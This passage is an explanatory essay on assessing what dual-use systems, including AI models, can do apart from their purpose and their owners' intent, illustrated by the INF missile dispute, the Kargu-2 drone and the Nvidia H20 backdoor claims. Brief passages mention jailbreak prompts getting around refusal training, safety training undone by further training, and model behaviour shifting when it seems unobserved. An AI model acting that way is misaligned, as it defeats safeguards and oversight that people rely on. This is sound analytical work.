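# Assessing what a dual-use AI system can do separately from what it is meant for

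## Capability, purpose and intent

A dual-use technology has both accepted civilian uses and military or harmful ones. The centrifuges that enrich uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. Artificial intelligence is also dual-use. *Converging Risks* (2026), published by the Federation of American Scientists, a US think tank, gives two examples. A system that helps a researcher analyse a biological dataset may also make harmful experiments easier, and a system that helps defenders find weaknesses in software may help attackers exploit them faster.

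Calling a system dual-use is a claim about what people could do with it, and the claim can be true even if everyone who owns the system is harmless. Kitchen knives and spreadsheets are also dual-use, so the label establishes less than people who use it tend to think. In disputes, it is usually combined with other claims. Someone who calls an AI system a weapon may mean that it could be used as one, that its developer built it as one, or that its present owner is about to attack someone with it. Any of these can be true while the others are false, and each requires different evidence.

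### Capability and function

*Capabilities* (Beverley, Limbaugh and colleagues, 2024) is a paper in applied ontology, a field that fixes definitions so that separate databases can use the same terms. It gives the example of a flathead screwdriver, whose function is to drive screws because somebody designed it to do that. The screwdriver's shape and stiffness also let it open paint cans, and nobody had to design it for that. Because people want their paint cans open, this is also one of its capabilities.

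The terms "capability" and "function" both rely on the idea of a disposition, which is something a thing would do in the right circumstances because of its physical make-up, even if those circumstances never arise. Salt, for example, is soluble even if it never touches water. Beverley and colleagues define a capability as a disposition that some person or group has an interest in seeing realised. A function is a disposition that a thing has because a designer, or evolution, gave it the make-up to act in that way. Every function is therefore a capability, but many capabilities are not functions. For example, a car engine's waste heat warms the cabin, although engineers don't design the engine to produce it.

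The interest in question need not be a decent one. Beverley and colleagues consider a man with no conscience who can kill without hesitation. This counts as a capability for a drug cartel hiring gunmen, but not for his neighbours. The definition therefore allows for harmful capabilities without requiring that anyone designed them in.

Now suppose the owner sets the screwdriver aside for opening paint cans only. It has acquired a role. Beverley and colleagues distinguish roles from dispositions by asking whether a thing would have to change physically to gain or lose the property. The screwdriver would have to bend or snap to lose its ability to open cans, but it loses its role if its owner changes his mind. Inspecting the screwdriver therefore won't reveal what he intends to use it for. Similarly, a company can decide in one meeting to move an AI model from answering customers to planning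 break-ins, without changing any of the model's parameters.

A system's intended purpose is the use its developer says it was made for, or the use its design shows it was made for. This is close to function in the ontologists' sense, except that a function comes with the ability to perform it, while developers sometimes announce purposes that their products cannot serve. General-purpose language models are also hard to describe by intended purpose, because their developers can state one only loosely, as help with many kinds of work. Much of what such a model can do is more like a screwdriver's ability to open a paint can than its ability to drive a screw.

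### What it means for a model to be able to do something

One can find out whether a screwdriver will open a lid by trying it. A language model may solve a problem and then fail it when it is reworded, so the question of what the model can do needs a more careful answer. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) borrows an answer from the philosophy of human abilities. Its running example is a man, Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries.

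Someone who correctly identifies one vase as a forgery may have guessed, so one success is very little evidence that they can detect forgeries. They need to be right over a range of vases before anyone should credit them with the ability. How wide the range must be depends on what is at stake. Harding and Sharadin note that for some harmful capabilities, even one success in any situation may be cause for concern.

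Suppose instead that Kevin gets the vase wrong in a dark room. Here they use a distinction from cognitive science between competence, the ability itself, and performance, what someone manages on a given occasion. The dark affects Kevin's performance but not his competence. A language model's performance similarly depends on the wording of the prompt, the method of picking each next word, the tools it can call and the filters around it. Prompts can change performance without changing the model itself. Showing a model a few worked examples, or prompting it to reason step by step, raises its scores on many tasks. A "jailbreak" prompt, written to get around a model's training to refuse, can turn a refusal into an answer.

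Success can also mislead, because a system can give the right answer without having the ability being tested. Kevin may have seen these vases before and memorised the labels. A model told to output 57 whatever the question will give the correct sum of 23 and 34 without adding anything. Harding and Sharadin cite a real case, in which researchers found that GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, had largely memorised a standard set of cause-and-effect test problems.

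Their proposal, the conditional analysis of model abilities, deals with these cases together. Crudely, a model can do X if it would reliably succeed at X when it "tried". The quotation marks are there because the word implies no will or desire. A model "tries" to do X when being directed at X is the best explanation of its output. Spelled out, the analysis runs:

A model can do X if and only if there is some set of background conditions under which, across many queries, it reliably succeeds at X when it tries.

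Harding and Sharadin also give a practical test of whether a model is trying to do a task. Its output should change when something relevant to the task changes, and not otherwise. If the model is really adding, replacing 23 with 24 should change the answer, but replacing "plus" with "the sum of" should not. The model ordered to output 57 fails because its answer stays the same when the numbers change.

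Because of the words "some set of background conditions", one failed test does not prove inability. Reliable success in a single set-up, for the right reasons, is enough to establish the capability, so a failure rules out only the set-up in which it happened. To show that a model cannot do something, an assessor would have to rule out every reasonable set-up, and in practice can only search hard and describe the search. Many apparent failures are also not attempts. A model's refusal to write malicious software is no evidence about whether it could, and Harding and Sharadin would have the assessor discard such outputs before counting successes. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) adds that a single failed item may result from an accident of text generation, an ambiguous question, or marking software that misread the answer.

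Harding and Sharadin raise a difficult case for their analysis, in which safety training is so thorough that no prompt could get a model to attempt some harmful task. Most people would say the training had removed the ability, yet it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. They suggest a repair from the philosophical literature, which requires that the model have some action available to it that would lead it to do the task if it tried that action. They treat the case as hypothetical. Safety training as they describe it mostly changes how often a model tries, leaves its chances of success when it tries about the same, and can be undone with a little further training. This matters for a dual-use system because a person with bad plans will look for a set-up in which the model does try.

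### Capability as a matter of degree

In real assessments, capability is usually a matter of degree, though this section has so far treated it as yes-or-no. *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann et al., 2026) also treats capabilities as dispositions, and compares them with fragility. A wine glass is fragile because it would break if something struck it hard enough, and one measures how fragile it is by finding the force at which it breaks. Similarly, on the paper's view, one measures a model's mathematical ability by finding how its chance of success changes as the problems get harder.

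They write the quantity as *p*(*v* | *π*, *θ*), the probability of a behaviour *v* given the features *π* of the situation and the properties *θ* of the system. The assessor holds the system fixed, varies the situation and plots the result. For arithmetic, the relevant features might be the number of digits or steps. For a cyberattack, they might be the number of weaknesses an attacker must exploit in sequence, or how much specialist knowledge the attack requires.

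A single score hides all of this. Suppose two models each solve 60 of 100 hacking exercises. One solves every exercise of up to three steps and nothing longer, while the other solves six in ten at any length. Only the second would help an attacker with a ten-step job. Voudouris and colleagues criticize the single score by comparing it to measuring the temperature of tea with eight crude indicators, such as a piece of chocolate, a hand and glass tubes of unknown liquids, each with one threshold for a reaction. If five react, the tea's temperature is reported as 62.5%. That figure rises as the tea gets hotter, but it also depends on which indicators are used.

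Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, makes a similar point with mazes. The share of mazes a system solves describes its performance on that set, and it falls if somebody adds harder ones. The largest maze it can reliably solve is closer to a fact about the system. An assessor can't observe this limit directly and has to infer it from many performances, and the inference is only as good as the assessor's understanding of what makes a maze hard.

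Voudouris and colleagues acknowledge the main weakness of this approach, which is that there is no mature theory of what makes a task difficult for a language model. They offer a standard for measurement, but most current tests do not meet it.

### Three things people call intent

People use the word "intent" for at least three facts about an AI system. Suppose a developer builds a model that finds flaws in software so that companies can check their own code. That is the model's intended purpose, and the evidence for it is in design documents, training choices and what the developer tells customers. A criminal group then buys access to break into hospitals. The group's plan is intent in the strict sense, meaning what a person, company or state plans to do with a system. The evidence for it is in the group's messages, payments and past conduct.

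A model's propensity is what it tends to do when it could act in several ways. For example, a model given a broad instruction to get into a test network might come across a stranger's password, which it could use, ignore or report. Voudouris and colleagues treat propensity, like capability, as a disposition. Capability shows in how behaviour varies with the difficulty of the task, and propensity shows in how it varies with incentives, such as whether the prompt presents a harmful act as justified or whether there are signs that somebody is watching. Measuring propensity has its own difficulties, because changing a task's stated purpose can change what the model does. Capability and propensity are conceptually independent, so a model may be very good at writing malicious software but almost never write any, or be willing to write it but bad at it.

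The third fact concerns a model's propensities, not its intent, which belongs to the people and institutions around it. The two become easier to confuse as models come to act for long stretches without supervision, and the Federation of American Scientists allows that AI systems might themselves become a source of threat. When they are confused, a developer can cite a model's good behavior as though it answered a question about the developer's customers, and an accuser can cite a model's bad behavior as though it revealed a government's plans.

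### Threat as capability times intent

Defence analysts use the formula "threat = capability × intent". Greenhough, in *The origin of threat assessment*, traces it to what appears to be its source, a 1958 article by the political scientist J. David Singer about disarmament in the Cold War. Singer wrote "Threat-Perception = Estimated Capability x Estimated Intent", and later users dropped "perception" and "estimated". Those words matter because Singer's equation describes the threat one side perceives based on its own estimates, so two governments can look at the same arsenal and perceive different threats.

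Multiplying capability by intent means that the threat is zero if either is zero. Singer wanted to reduce capability by moving weapons into United Nations custody. Greenhough observes that the Cold War threat eventually ended because the intent disappeared instead, when the Soviet Union fell.

Capability and intent cannot substitute for each other. If threat is scored as capability multiplied by intent, each from 0 to 1, then a system with a capability of 0.8 and unknown intent could pose a threat anywhere from 0 to 0.8. Anyone who concludes that the system is a threat from its capability alone has implicitly set intent to 1. People make the opposite mistake just as often when they say "We would never use it that way." They set intent to 0 and assume it will stay there even if the government changes, the company is sold or the model is stolen.

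Intent has no unit of measurement, and the formula should not be relied on for precise calculation. The Federation of American Scientists uses a longer version, risk as threat times vulnerability times consequence, and warns that it is a heuristic rather than a literal equation, because the factors influence one another and adversaries adapt. A state that acquires a new capability may form plans it did not have before. Whether capability is therefore evidence of intent is a separate and much-disputed question.

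The formula does not include intended purpose. The developer's reasons for building a system affect the threat only through what the system can do or what the people who hold it plan to do. A developer's design choices may reveal something about those plans if the developer is also the user, but they reveal much less if it sells the system to anyone who wants it.

### The assessor's four questions

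1. **What can it do now?** The first job is to say what "it" is. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, would have an evaluator record the system's name and version, whether it is a base model or one with further training, and the conditions of the test, including settings, tools and computing budget. The choice can reverse the answer. A fragile glass in a padded box is still fragile, as Voudouris and colleagues put it, and a model behind a content filter may be able to do things that the product as a whole will not.

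2. **What could it do after modification?** The answer means nothing until the assessor names the change: new software around the model, further training, or the removal of its safeguards, which are the refusal training, filters and monitoring that limit what users get. Taking away an outside filter leaves the model untouched and exposes what it could do all along. Further training produces what Harding and Sharadin count as a different model, although if a very small amount of it brings out a skill, they take that as indirect evidence that the original had the skill already.

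3. **What did its developer make it for?** This is a question about the past. Documents and design choices bear on it, and the answer stays the same whoever buys the system.

4. **What will people use it for?** This one is about the future and about particular people. It can have as many answers as the system has users, and any of them can change overnight while the system sits untouched on its server.

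## How the parties argue, and how to sort their claims

Parties to a real dispute rarely address the four questions one at a time. An accuser asks what a system can do, its owner answers with what it is for, and both believe they have won. Six arguments of this kind recur. Four of them appear in a long dispute between the United States and Russia over missiles, in which both governments argued at length and a later test settled part of the matter.

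The quarrel concerned the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in December 1987. It banned land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, but not those launched from ships or aircraft. From 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of breaking the treaty, Russia made accusations of its own, and the treaty lapsed on 2 August 2019. Unless otherwise noted, the details below come from the US Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, which was last updated on the day the treaty ended.

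### "It is civilian"

The United States tests its missile defences against target missiles. One of these, the Hera, used motors from retired Minuteman II long-range missiles and flew about 1,000 kilometres. Russia complained that such a rocket has the characteristics of an intermediate-range missile and can cover the banned distances. The United States replied that the Hera was a research booster and had never carried a warhead. It added that the treaty expressly allowed old booster stages in research and development, and restricted only missiles tested or deployed to deliver weapons.

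This is a strong defence against the charge of breaking the treaty, but it doesn't address the charge about capability, because all of it could be true of a rocket that would carry a warhead 1,000 kilometres if somebody fitted one. The claim "it is for research", like the more common "it is civilian", describes what the developer made the system for without establishing what the system can do.

Sometimes the civilian label is accurate and the accuser still has a case. In early January 2020, when Libya was under a UN arms embargo, a ship from Jordan, the *Sunrise Ace*, unloaded more than 500 civilian four-wheel-drive vehicles at Benghazi, in territory controlled by the commander Khalifa Haftar. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) wrote that it would not normally treat civilian 4x4s as a breach, but people bolt guns onto them, and the scale and destination of this delivery should have raised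 suspicions. The panel called it technical non-compliance and accepted that the company could not reasonably have known at the time. Inspecting the vehicles would not have shown what they were for. The panel judged that from their number and recipient, helped by a dockside video in which a man says they are for "the Marshall", meaning Haftar.

### "It could, so it will"

The opposite mistake is to infer a plan from a capability. Between 2011 and 2013 Russia launched a new ballistic missile, the RS-26, four times. Two launches, one of them a failure, were on a route of about 5,800 kilometres, just long enough for the missile to count as intercontinental and fall outside the treaty. The other two covered only 2,050 kilometres. Several observers concluded that the short flights were evidence that Russia meant to get round the treaty, even if it had kept to the letter of it.

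This argument has some merit. Maynard Glitman, the treaty's chief US negotiator, told the Senate in 1988 that a single flight beyond 5,500 kilometres would exempt a missile from the treaty. A state that wanted a banned missile could therefore fly it that far once and call it intercontinental. The RS-26 exceeded the limit by only about 300 kilometres, while the Russian missiles it was reportedly developed from fly much farther.

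The short flights also have an innocent explanation, however. They ended at Sary-Shagan, where Russia tests its missile-defence radars, and Russian officials said the RS-26 was built to get past missile defences. Russia had sent older intercontinental missiles down the same route to gather data on how to do this.

We can't tell which of these accounts is right from the RS-26's ability to hit something 2,050 kilometres away, because every long-range missile can fly short. During ratification, the US defence secretary Frank Carlucci told the Senate that the Soviet Union could retarget its intercontinental missiles on Europe, and that the United States could do the same sort of thing. If every missile of a class has a capability, that capability is not evidence that a particular missile's owner has bad plans. Details such as the payload on the short flights might be, but they are probably classified.

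Russia's leaders reason in the same way when it suits them. After the US missile test of August 2019, described below, President Vladimir Putin said there were "no doubts" that the "real intention" of the United States in leaving the treaty was to free its hands to deploy missiles, according to The Moscow Times' *Putin Orders Reciprocal Russian Response to US Missile Test* (2019). In Interfax's *U.S. missile test thoroughly planned*, he argues that a test only 16 days after the treaty's end must have been prepared long before. He was right about the preparation, which was public. The Pentagon had announced in December 2017 that it was starting research on such missiles, within the treaty's limits, as a response to Russia's violation. The test can't show whether the Pentagon wanted the missiles because of the violation or used the violation as an excuse to get them, because that is a question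 about motives. US officials had made a similar leap in 2002, from what Iraq's aluminium tubes could do to what Iraq was planning.

### "It cannot do that"

A flat denial is the simplest reply to a charge about capability and, if true, the best one. The US accusation concerned a ground-launched cruise missile that Russia calls the 9M729. The U.S. State Department's *Russia's Violation of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018) says that Russia denied the missile's existence for more than four years. After the United States published the missile's name in late 2017, Russia acknowledged that it existed but denied that it could fly as far as alleged. Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said in November 2018 that Russia had launched it to its maximum range the year before, and that it had flown less than 480 kilometres.

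Days later Daniel Coats, the US Director of National Intelligence, set out the American case. He said Russia had first flown the missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for a missile meant for ships or aircraft. Russia had then flown the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher. In his account, each series of tests looked permissible by itself, but together they gave Russia a missile that could fly the banned distance from a mobile launcher.

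The 480-kilometre flight does not settle this, even if it happened as Ryabkov described. The treaty defined a cruise missile's range as the distance it could cover in its standard design before the fuel ran out, and a missile can land short of that if it turns or comes down with fuel left. In the terms Harding and Sharadin use for language models, the flight was a performance and the range is a competence. Ryabkov said the two were the same, but that was the point in dispute.

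In January 2019 Russia showed the missile's canister to foreign military attachés and said it was longer than an older model's to make room for a bigger warhead and guidance system. No US or NATO officials came. They objected that nobody can tell how far a missile flies by looking at its canister. That is correct, but it also meant that nothing Russia could exhibit would help its case. Washington said it would accept only the verified destruction of the missile.

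Outsiders disagreed, at least about the evidence. VOA, the US government-funded broadcaster, reported that the Dutch government had confirmed the violation from its own intelligence, while the director of the Russian Nuclear Forces Project, an independent research group, insisted that the United States could have only indirect evidence of the range. The public record favors the American charge, which explains both series of flights and which a second government says it confirmed independently. But the flight data are secret, so members of the public who believe either side are relying on trust.

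### "Not without modification"

Russia's main counter-charge concerned Aegis Ashore, a land-based version of the missile-defence system on US Navy ships. The site in Romania became operational in May 2016, and the United States was preparing another in Poland. Atlantic Council's *Top Pentagon Official Disputes Russian Claims that Aegis Ashore Violates INF Treaty* reports that each site was to hold 24 SM-3 interceptors in a launcher called the Mk 41. On ships, the Navy uses the Mk 41 to fire both interceptors and Tomahawk cruise missiles, which fall within the range the treaty covers. Tomahawks were legal on ships, but Russia saw the same launcher in Romania as a land-based launcher for a banned missile. TASS, the Russian state news agency, quoted Ryabkov as calling it "perhaps, our greatest alarm".

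The US State Department answered in December 2017 that the launcher in Romania shared some structural parts with the one used on ships, but lacked the software, fire-control hardware, support equipment and other infrastructure needed to launch a Tomahawk.

On the law, the United States had the better argument. The Federation of American Scientists' *Sunday's US Missile Launch, Explained* points out that a launcher broke the treaty only once somebody had launched a prohibited missile from it on land, and nobody had. On the engineering, Russia had only an American promise that it could not check, and some American critics thought the promise was weak. Postol (2019), in *Russia May Have Violated the INF Treaty*, argued that crews could store Tomahawks at the sites and launch them from there, and The Nation's *Is Russia Solely to Blame for Violations of the INF Treaty?* describes the necessary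 changes as relatively simple. In January 2019, according to press reports, Russian diplomats proposed an exchange of demonstrations, which Washington refused. Russia would have shown that the 9M729 could not fly the banned distances, and the United States would have shown that nobody could convert the launchers in Romania.

Then, on 18 August 2019, the Pentagon launched a Tomahawk from the ground on San Nicolas Island, California, and hit a target more than 500 kilometres away. The official notice, *DOD Conducts Ground-launched Cruise Missile Test* (Howe, 2019), mentions only a "ground mobile launcher". A Pentagon spokesperson identified it to Jane's, the defence publisher, as a Mk 41 (Willett, *US tests ground-launched missile concept previously banned under INF*). In the video, the launcher appeared to be bolted to a semi-trailer.

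"It's indisputable now," Putin said, according to *Putin orders Russia to respond after U.S. missile test* (Associated Press, 2019). Robert Carver, a Pentagon spokesman, replied that the Romanian site still could not fire offensive weapons of any kind. *Russia, China Criticize U.S. Missile Test* (Reif and Bugos, 2019) notes that the launcher in the test was configured differently from the one in Romania.

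The two men were talking about different claims. In Interfax's *U.S. missile test gives irrefutable evidence Americans violated INF Treaty*, Putin says the Americans had claimed that ground-based Mk 41 launchers could not fire Tomahawks. The test disproved that claim, but not the State Department's, which was about the system in Romania as equipped. The test did make conversion look more practical, however. The Federation of American Scientists judged that putting an existing missile into an existing launcher on short notice was no great feat of engineering, so being on land would not in itself stop the Romanian launchers from firing Tomahawks.

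Carver's reply also conceded, in effect, that the site could launch Tomahawks after modification. He said that this would need "industrial-level construction", with major equipment installation and software changes. Putin said that a software change would be enough, as the Warsaw Business Journal's *Tomahawk missile systems in Poland and Romania a threat to Russia* reports. They disagreed about how much modification the site would need, but neither said how many days it would take, which is what a Russian planner would most want to know.

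The United States later offered to discuss a way to confirm that there were no Tomahawks at the two sites, provided that Russia opened two missile bases of Washington's choosing. The offer appeared in a leaked paper described in WISH-TV's *Leaked text suggests possible US-Russia missile arrangement*. The Arms Control Association's *Russia, U.S., NATO Security Proposals* dates it to 26 January 2022, four weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine. Inspectors would have learned what was in the launchers on the day they looked, but the two sides would still have argued about what engineers could put there later. The Federation of American Scientists also suspected that Putin objected to missile defences in Europe as such, and that no inspection would have satisfied him.

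Arms-control negotiators have long dealt with systems that look alike by requiring a visible difference tied to what each one does. The INF Treaty had no such requirement for launchers, but its inspectors could tell the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside, by measuring the neutrons coming from the warheads. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) recounts this and adds that no comparable method exists for detecting in advance the harm an AI system might do.

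### "A human pressed the button"

Sometimes the parties agree that a system has two modes but dispute which one was used. The Kargu-2 is a small four-rotor drone, made by the Turkish company STM, that dives at its target and explodes. An operator can control it by hand. According to the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), it can also select and attack human targets by itself using machine learning.

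In March 2021 the UN Panel of Experts on Libya described an offensive that forces loyal to the internationally recognised government had begun a year earlier. It wrote that armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had attacked Haftar's retreating troops. It added that the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without a data connection to an operator. Around the start of June several publications reported that killer robots might have hunted down people on their own for the first time.

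The panel's wording does not establish that they did. Its "or" leaves open which weapons hit the convoys. A drone programmed to work without a connection may still have had one that day. The panel never stated that a person had died in an attack that no human supervised.

STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, denied that the drone had attacked autonomously and insisted that an operator has to press a button, The EurAsian Times reported. In TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*, the Turkish official İsmail Demir says that such an attack could not have happened because the Turkish armed forces have an unambiguous procedure for giving the final order. His argument holds only if whoever was flying the drones in Libya followed that procedure. STM's later publicity is consistent with the company's account. STM (2025) publicised a demonstration in which six Kargu drones flew in formation autonomously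 and attacked designated targets. In another, STM says, a swarm divided itself among three targets and struck on one operator's command. Neither demonstration is evidence about the software or settings used in Libya in 2020.

The case for suspecting an autonomous strike is that the drone's maker advertised the ability, and soldiers tend to use what they have, particularly where jamming makes a data link unreliable. In the maker's favor, nobody has publicly produced a record of such a strike. *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Rešlová's teaching case for the International Committee of the Red Cross, reprints two analysts' views. Jack McDonald of King's College London thought it sensible to say that the Kargu-2 could be used autonomously, but that outsiders did not necessarily know whether it had been. Zachary Kallenborn observed that a Kargu-2 looks exactly the same flying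 autonomously as it does under manual control. Wreckage and video therefore will not show whether a strike was autonomous, but the mission settings and the drone's logs might, if they survive and whoever holds them lets others examine them.

### "There is a hidden way in"

In the last move, a party alleges a capability that the system's owner cannot see. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned the US chip designer Nvidia to explain, with supporting documents, what the regulator called backdoor risks in the H20, an AI chip that Nvidia had designed for China to comply with US export limits. A backdoor is a hidden way to access or control a device. The regulator cited US lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips, and said that American experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them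 down remotely was mature.

Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoor that would allow remote access or control. Its chief security officer, David Reber, then argued at greater length on 5 August that the chips do not and should not have kill switches, because a built-in one would be a permanent weakness for hackers and hostile states to exploit. He cited the Clipper chip, an encryption device with built-in access for the authorities that the US government promoted in the 1990s. Researchers found flaws in it.

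China had reason to ask whether the H20 contained a backdoor, since members of the US Congress were openly proposing to make chips report their location. But those proposals showed only what some Americans wanted, and the regulator's notice identified no mechanism in the H20 itself. Reber gave good reasons why a sensible company would not build a backdoor, but they did not show that Nvidia had not built one. Chinese authorities then discouraged companies from buying the H20, and in November 2025 Nvidia reported only about $50 million of H20 sales for the quarter. By then, neither side had published evidence that would let an outsider decide who was right.

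Nvidia's denial is harder to prove than China's charge. Finding one working backdoor would prove the charge, but if somebody examined the whole chip and its software and found nothing, a sceptic could still say they had missed one.

### Sorting the claims

All six moves work because the claims are vague enough to be confused with one another. A tedious but effective remedy is to rewrite every charge and reply as a full sentence that names the system, the version, the task, the conditions and the degree of success. "Aegis Ashore is an offensive weapon" might become "The Mk 41 launchers in Romania, with the equipment and software installed in August 2019, can launch a Tomahawk that hits a target 500 kilometres away, nine times in ten." The "nine times in ten" is invented because no party to the dispute ever gave a figure, and that gap shows the assessor what to ask for.

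Labels are a poor substitute for such sentences. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) argue in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that terms such as "human-in-the-loop" and "fully autonomous" fail to describe how military AI behaves, since one munition may switch between human-authorised and AI-executed attacks depending on the mission. A sentence about the Kargu-2 should therefore include its attack mode as one of the conditions.

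The next step is to assign each sentence to one of the four questions, which the table below shortens to "now", "after modification", "made for" and "will use for". A sentence that seems to fit two questions usually contains two claims and needs splitting. Claims about past use, such as the panel's about Libya, can go with the fourth question because they too concern what people do with a system. They are easier to settle than predictions because past use may have left records.

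The assessor should then mark what kind of evidence could settle each claim. Some claims can be settled by a test or a physical inspection, while others need documents or witnesses. If no available evidence could settle a claim, the assessor should record that rather than side with the more confident party. It also helps to note whether a test could both confirm and refute the claim. A search for a backdoor, for example, could confirm that one exists but could not rule it out.

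Here is the Mk 41 dispute after this treatment, as it stood following the August 2019 test.

| Claim, written out | Question | What could settle it | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Mk 41 on land, equipped for the purpose, can send a Tomahawk more than 500 km | Now | A test | Shown once, on 18 August 2019; reliability unknown |
| The Romanian site, as equipped in August 2019, can launch a Tomahawk | Now | Inspection and a demonstration at the site | Rests on the US denial |
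| The site could do so after a software change alone | After modification | A trial on an identical launcher, or full engineering records | Putin says yes, the Pentagon says no |
| The site could do so after construction, new equipment and new software | After modification | The same | Both sides' statements imply yes; neither says how long it would take |
| The United States built the site to intercept missiles | Made for | Documents and witnesses | The interceptors fit this; critics doubt that the radar is good enough |
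| The United States will put Tomahawks there | Will use for | Documents and witnesses for present plans; nothing for decisions not yet made | Open |

Putin treated the first row as proof of the second and used both to warn that a covert deployment, the last row, was possible. American officials denied the second row and were much less forthcoming about the two below it. A figure for the fourth row, with enough engineering detail for the other side's experts to check, would have been the most useful contribution from either side. Russia would have plenty of warning if conversion takes a year and many cranes, but if it takes a weekend, the American assurance about the present state of the launchers is worth very little even if it is true.

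Russia's most prominent claim, that the launchers violated the INF Treaty, has no row in the table because it combines a fact about the launchers with a reading of the rule. The rule depended on whether anyone had launched a banned missile from a launcher of that type on land, and nobody had done so before the treaty lapsed. A launcher could therefore have been capable of firing Tomahawks all along without breaking the treaty. If the United States had held its August test three weeks earlier, while the treaty was still in force, the argument would have shifted to whether the launcher on the trailer was the same type as the launchers in Romania.

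## Whether the rule asks about capability or purpose

The INF Treaty's rule for launchers showed that an assessor can measure a capability correctly and still not answer the legal question. The assessor should therefore read the rule before testing the system and work out which of the four questions the decision depends on. Two or three words in a rule can determine which question applies, and a party that loses under one reading will usually argue for the other.

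### Chemicals and missiles

Chlorine disinfects drinking water, and armies used it as a poison gas in the First World War. A treaty that banned every chemical capable of poisoning people would shut down the chemical industry. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, therefore treats toxic chemicals as weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research and protection against chemical attack.

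The same tank of chlorine can thus be a chemical weapon in one owner's hands and a water-treatment supply in another's. The drafters wrote "purposes", but they were asking what the holder plans to do, which is the fourth question, about intent. For shells and other devices, they asked instead what the developer made them for. These count as weapons if somebody "specifically designed" them to harm people with toxic chemicals.

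A rule about purpose would be worthless if owners could comply just by claiming a permitted purpose. The exemption therefore applies only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". An inspector can check this without knowing the owner's intentions, because a laboratory that tests gas masks needs grams of nerve agent, not tonnes.

The purpose test also works well for newly invented chemicals. The convention has lists of particular chemicals, which determine what states must declare and what inspectors may visit, and the Novichok nerve agents were not on them until 2020. The Novichok used in the English city of Salisbury in 2018 was still a chemical weapon because the convention's definition doesn't depend on the lists, whereas a ban on listed chemicals alone would not have covered it.

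The UN Security Council has tried both kinds of wording on Iran's missiles. Resolution 1929, of June 2010, barred Iran from any activity related to ballistic missiles "capable of delivering nuclear weapons". Resolution 2231 replaced this ban in 2015, after Iran reached a nuclear deal with six other countries. It only "called upon" Iran to avoid activity related to missiles "designed to be capable of delivering nuclear weapons".

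Under the old wording, an assessor mainly needed figures for range and payload. Governments often use a threshold from the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal group of exporting states that is strictest about missiles able to carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. Several Iranian missiles exceed that. Under the new wording, Iran said the resolution did not cover these missiles because it had designed them only for conventional warheads. It also said the negotiators had added "designed to be" specifically to exclude them. France, Germany and the United Kingdom disagreed. In November 2019, for example, they wrote to the UN that a new variant of Iran's Shahab-3 missile was technically capable of delivering a nuclear weapon, and they treated its flight as inconsistent with the resolution.

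Iran has a point about the drafting, because the European reading makes the added words almost redundant. Engineers design every missile to have the range it has. But Iran's reading would make the rule very hard to apply. A missile that can carry a tonne of conventional explosive can carry a nuclear warhead of the same size and weight, and the evidence of what its designers intended is in files that Iran doesn't publish. In September 2025 the three European governments completed a procedure to bring back the earlier resolutions, including the "capable of" wording. Iran, Russia and China deny that this was valid, so governments now disagree about which wording is in force as well as about what it means.

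### Two ways to write a rule for AI

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classifies most AI systems by intended purpose, defined as the use the provider intends, as specified in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Software for ranking job applicants is high-risk and subject to many duties, while much the same software sold for ranking holiday photographs is not. Classification therefore depends on the third question, what the developer made the system for, and most of the evidence comes from documents the developer writes.

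The Act partly addresses convenient labelling by requiring the provider of a high-risk system to also consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use that departs from the intended purpose but may result from human behaviour that one could have expected. To foresee misuse, the provider has to know what the system can do. But foreseeable misuse only adds to the provider's duties when a system is already high-risk, and does not make a system high-risk.

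Purpose also determines which systems the Act exempts. It does not apply to systems supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". If a company sells the same image-recognition system to an army and to farmers, the Act still applies to the farmers' copies. It also applies to police who take over a system that the army had been using. The exemption does not depend on how dangerous a system is, so one copy can be exempt when an identical copy is not.

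Sorting by purpose does not work well for general-purpose models, so the EU's AI Act sorts them by capability. A general-purpose model is classed as having "systemic risk", and its provider takes on extra duties, if its capabilities match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. The Act presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic, although the provider can argue that its model is an exception. The operation count is easy to check but is only a proxy for capability. Because the definition is relative to the most advanced models, an unchanged model could meet it one year and no longer meet it two years later. The amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025 mostly concerned the timetable for high-risk systems and the burden on companies, and would not change the definitions of intended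 purpose and foreseeable misuse.

The United States briefly had a rule based more purely on capability. Executive order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023, defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a large, broadly trained model that "exhibits, or could be easily modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples included helping non-experts to make biological weapons and automating powerful cyberattacks. Models met the definition "even if they are provided to end users with technical safeguards", so a developer could not avoid it by training a model to refuse such tasks.

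The order's test was thus what a model could do, either now or after modification, regardless of what anyone wanted it for. Its weakness was that the drafters did not specify how easy the modification had to be or how well the model had to perform. For reporting, they relied instead on a threshold of computing power, as the EU did. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

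### Anthropic and the Department of War

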